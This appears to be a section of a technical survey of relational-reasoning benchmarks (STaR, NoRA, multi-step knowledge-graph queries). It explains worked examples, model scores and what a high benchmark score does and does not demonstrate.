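In CLUTRR, a single path gives the answer, but STaR, which Khalid and Schockaert built, requires a model to combine several paths. Half of STaR uses eight relations between regions in space, and the other half uses thirteen relations between time intervals. In the spatial half, for example, if region A touches B from outside and B lies strictly inside C, then A must partly overlap C or lie inside it. Suppose a second path runs through region D, which lies inside A, touches A's boundary, and partly overlaps C. This path alone implies that A partly overlaps C or contains it, so only partial overlap fits both paths.

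EpiGNN can do this elimination by taking the lowest value for each relation and rescaling. If it has learned the rules exactly, the two paths give:

| Relation of A to C | First path | Second path | Lowest value, rescaled | Sum, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly overlaps | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Inside, touching the boundary | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Inside, not touching | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
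| Contains, touching the boundary | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Contains, not touching | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |

A network that sums its messages, as most GNNs do, keeps four impossible relations in play.

The models were trained on graphs with up to three paths of at most four relations. EpiGNN averaged 96% on the spatial half and scored 80% on its hardest problems, which had three paths of nine relations. The edge transformer also did well, especially on the spatial half. In a later comparison with six paths of nine relations, it scored 70% on the spatial half, where EpiGNN scored 85%, and 19% on the temporal half. It ran out of memory on larger graphs. EpiGNN still scored 74% and 77% on the two halves with eight paths of fifteen relations.

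R5 and the theorem prover did badly, partly because Khalid and Schockaert gave them a score of zero on chains of five or more relations, where they took over 30 minutes. A time limit is a poor test of reasoning, but more time would not have been enough, because neither method can represent "one of these three relations holds".

EpiGNN's success depends on whether it multiplies the values or takes the lowest one. Multiplying worked better on CLUTRR and GraphLog, and taking the lowest worked better on STaR. Khalid and Schockaert found that neither the training data nor the validation data showed which to use, so the designer has to choose this part of the reasoning method in advance.

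### Facts that lie off the path

Das and colleagues built NoRA, published in October 2025, to break the assumption that the useful facts lie on paths between the two people in the question. NoRA has 284 rules about families, homes, schools and jobs. Several relations can hold between the same two people, and a model must predict all of them. Four measures describe how hard a problem is:

- *Depth* is the number of rule applications in the shortest derivation.
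- *Width* counts the different derivations needed to cover every reading of an ambiguous story, including proofs that a reading is impossible.
- *Backtrack load* is the number of rule applications divided by the number of entities involved.
- *Off-path edge count* is the number of facts in the derivation that lie on no path between the two entities.

The training problems have a depth of at most 6, a width of at most 5, a backtrack load of at most 1.5 and at most two off-path facts. Each test set exceeds one of these limits.

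In one NoRA example, Ann is Todd's maternal aunt, but the derivation needs Wes, who is on no path between them. These three facts have that structure:

- sister(Ann, Kim)
- parent(Kim, Todd)
- mother(Kim, Wes)

The path from Ann to Todd goes through Kim and shows only that Ann is his aunt. The third fact shows that Kim is a woman, so she is Todd's mother and Ann, her sister, is his maternal aunt. The off-path edge count is 1.

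A problem can also require backtracking without any off-path facts. Suppose Ram and Irfan are schoolmates and Lola is Ram's parent. Under NoRA's rules, schoolmates live in the same place, anyone with a schoolmate is underage, and underage children live where their parents live, so Irfan and Lola live in the same place. The derivation uses the first fact twice, to show that Irfan lives in the same place as Ram and that Ram is underage, which is needed to conclude from the second fact that Ram lives where Lola does. It takes six steps for three people, a backtrack load of 2.

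### Eliminating an ambiguous fact

Some NoRA stories include facts of the form "one of these is true". In one example, John is Mary's child, lives in Rome and goes to school with Eve. Mary is Bob's colleague. Bob lives in either Paris or Rome, and Eve is the child of either Ann or Paul. There are four readings:

| Bob lives in | Eve is the child of | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | Ann | no |
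| Paris | Paul | no |
| Rome | Ann | yes |
| Rome | Paul | yes |

Because John has a schoolmate, he is underage and lives with his mother, so Mary lives in Rome. Colleagues live in the same place, so Bob lives there too. Nobody can live in two places, which rules out Paris. A relation counts as an answer only if it holds in every consistent reading, so "lives in" holds between Bob and Rome. No relation holds between Eve and Ann, because one of the two remaining readings makes Paul the parent.

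### Scores on NoRA

The table shows the percentage of questions for which a model predicted exactly the right set of relations. Edge transformers and the older relation-aware transformers can hold only one vector per pair of entities, so when a story gave several relations for a pair, the researchers either kept one or averaged their vectors.

| Model | Like training | Depth | Width | Backtracking | Off-path |
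|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge transformer, one relation kept | 89 | 74 | 70 | 25 | 6 |
| Edge transformer, averaged | 90 | 49 | 79 | 79 | 4 |
| Relation-aware transformer, averaged | 90 | 68 | 67 | 54 | 3 |
| EpiGNN, multiplying | 52 | 60 | 49 | 16 | 1 |
| NBFNet | 58 | 53 | 46 | 15 | 1 |
| R-GCN | 35 | 67 | 28 | 5 | 3 |

R5 and the theorem provers are missing from the table because their designs do not suit the task. No model could handle the off-path questions. The table gives no credit to a model that finds "aunt" but misses "maternal aunt". With partial credit for such answers, the averaged edge transformer scored 0.50 out of 1 on the off-path questions.

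The other columns are less reliable. The R-GCN did much better on deep problems than on problems like those in training, because deep problems found by random sampling are often easy in other ways. Once Das and colleagues controlled for width and backtracking, the averaged edge transformer fell from above 80% at depth 4 to between 20% and 60% at depth 6.

The width score also overstates how well the models reason. If a story leaves open who Rob's colleague is, a model can ignore the ambiguity and still work out that Rob is Daisy's brother. Only 390 of the 6,452 width problems required the model to rule out a possible interpretation, and the edge transformer got 51% of those right, against 81% of the rest. Its backtracking score was 79% with ambiguous facts and 6% without them. Das and colleagues attribute the higher score to shortcuts.

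They also tested OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, giving them all the rules. o3 was nearly perfect when problems needed no off-path facts, but it solved none of the depth-7 problems that needed three of them. Far stronger models have since replaced both, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

The ranking of models also depends on the rules. Das and colleagues built a second world, HetioNet, with 55 rules about drugs, diseases and genes. EpiGNN, taking lowest values, answered 77% of its off-path questions correctly, against 50% for the edge transformer. On deep problems, the edge transformer scored 91% and EpiGNN 35%.

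### Attempts to do better on NoRA

In June 2026, the edge transformer still had by far the strongest results on NoRA, according to *Project Auto-World* (2026). *Project Auto-World* searches for small graphs, with at most eight entities, that the edge transformer gets wrong. A language model writes programs that generate graphs, and the programs that cause the most errors are kept as starting points for new ones. The four measures of difficulty do not fully explain which graphs were hard.

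Training on such graphs helps, but the gains may be narrow. An edge transformer trained on graphs from one generator scored 99% on new graphs from that generator but 4% to 13% on graphs from the others. Edge transformers trained on evolved graphs scored 50% to 68% on evolved graphs from a later round. A version called SuperET, trained on a broader mixture, largely withstood further rounds of the same search, but an AI agent that could run its own experiments found graphs that SuperET failed on.

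Mohsenvand's layer is another candidate. Because it keeps a state for every pair, it could in principle record that Kim is Wes's mother and use that to work out how Ann is related to Todd. A perfect CLUTRR score does not show that the layer can do this.

### Multi-step questions over incomplete graphs

A separate group of tests combines reasoning with link prediction. The question "In which city is Ann's employer?" needs two links, and one or both may be missing from the graph. *Adapting Neural Link Predictors for Data-Efficient Complex Query Answering* (2023) describes the standard benchmark, which covers three graphs, including FB15k-237, and 14 question shapes, five of them with "not". In this benchmark, an answer counts as hard if a model has to predict at least one missing link to find it.

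*CQD-SHAP* (2025) reports an analysis by Gregucci and colleagues in which 98.1% of the answers to two-step questions need only one predicted link, and the other 1.9% need two. For example, if the question is which city Ann's employer is in and the graph records her employer, the model has to predict only the city.

Averages hide failures on this small remainder. If a model gets 40% of the one-link answers right and none of the two-link answers, its overall score is 39.2%, but it would be 20% in a test with equal numbers of each kind. Gregucci and colleagues built balanced sets with 10,000 two-step answers of each kind and added longer question shapes. According to *Counting Still Counts* (2025), they found that the best methods do much worse when every link is missing.

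*Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors* (2020) answers multi-step questions with a model trained only on single links and combines its scores with fuzzy logic. It beat systems trained on multi-step questions, which is less surprising if most test answers require predicting only one link. GNN-QE's gain from using NBFNet for its relation steps probably also comes from better link prediction.

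### What a high score means

| Test | A high score shows that a model can | It does not show that a model can |
|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR, from graphs | Apply two-step rules repeatedly along a longer chain | Combine several paths or read the facts from text |
| GraphLog | Learn an unfamiliar set of rules from examples | Handle much larger graphs |
| STaR | Rule out relations using several paths | Use facts that lie off those paths |
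| NoRA, width | Answer questions about stories with ambiguous facts | Eliminate the impossible readings |
| NoRA, off-path | Find and use side facts under NoRA's rules | Do the same under other rules |
| Standard multi-step queries | Predict a single missing link within a longer question | Chain several predictions |

Even a perfect score shows only that a model works on the sizes and shapes in the test set. Mohsenvand went beyond this for a simpler task, deciding whether one person is another's ancestor. After training on at most 16 statements, the layer correctly answered every question about sets of 1,000. Two finite checks on the trained weights proved that all 23 layers that had learned the task are correct for any number of statements, provided that the family graph has no cycles and the language model reads each statement correctly.
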